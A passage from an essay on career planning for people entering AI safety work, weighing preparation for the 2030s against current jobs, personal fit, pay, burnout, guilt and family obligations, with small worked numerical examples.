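Lawsen seems right about jobs that exist now. He is less convincing about preparation for the 2030s, because hiring managers can't see that too few people are training for jobs that don't exist yet. Even a rough estimate of the kind Cook wanted could reveal such a shortage. Funders and advisers could then create training places or publish the estimate, and newcomers could weigh it against their own fit.

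Personal fit would still decide many cases. If one more person preparing for the 2030s is worth 30% more than one more working now, but a particular student would be twice as good at the work available now, she should do that work. Cotton-Barratt's results support this, since he concluded that early and late work were of broadly similar value, and that an unusually good opportunity in one often beats a typical one in the other. A student who would do equally well at either has much more reason to prepare for the 2030s.

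### Limits the calculations leave out

Money can rule out a path that would have more impact. One commenter on Lawsen's post, an independent alignment researcher, had avoided a PhD partly because industry paid so much more. The researcher now has to work harder to learn academic rigour, publish papers and gain credibility, but thinks the freedom to choose which skills to learn has been worth it. The engineer in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* has saved enough for six months of job-hunting, so she has a deadline that will probably come well before transformative AI does.

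Burnout can outweigh the gains from working longer hours. Suppose someone works 60-hour weeks in 2027 and gets 20% more done, but runs a 30% risk of burning out and losing the whole of 2028. If the two years count equally, as in the four cases, she gains 0.2 years of work and loses 0.3 on average. Short timelines justify that pace only if 2027 matters at least one and a half times as much as 2028. A reader of the student's post on planning 80,000 hours argued that work which comes naturally to people helps protect them from burnout, which is another reason to give weight to fit.

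Guilt can wear people down as well. Rodriguez told Lawsen that for years she never kept a job longer than 12 months. Whenever someone suggested a role that might do more good, she felt ashamed if she didn't consider it seriously. Lawsen has seen others stay in jobs he thought were excellent while feeling terrible and spending their energy on job applications. If people don't feel secure enough to risk failure, he advises them to fix that before they attempt anything very ambitious.

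Family obligations can change the numbers. If the PhD student looks after a parent in the evenings, she may have time to finish her thesis but little time for safety research alongside it. If her overlap falls from 60% to 20%, the multiplier rises from 1.11 to 1.21, and finishing no longer beats a safety job with normal hours. If that job is in another city and nobody else can care for her parent, she can't take it, whatever the multiplier, and should compare only the options that let her stay.
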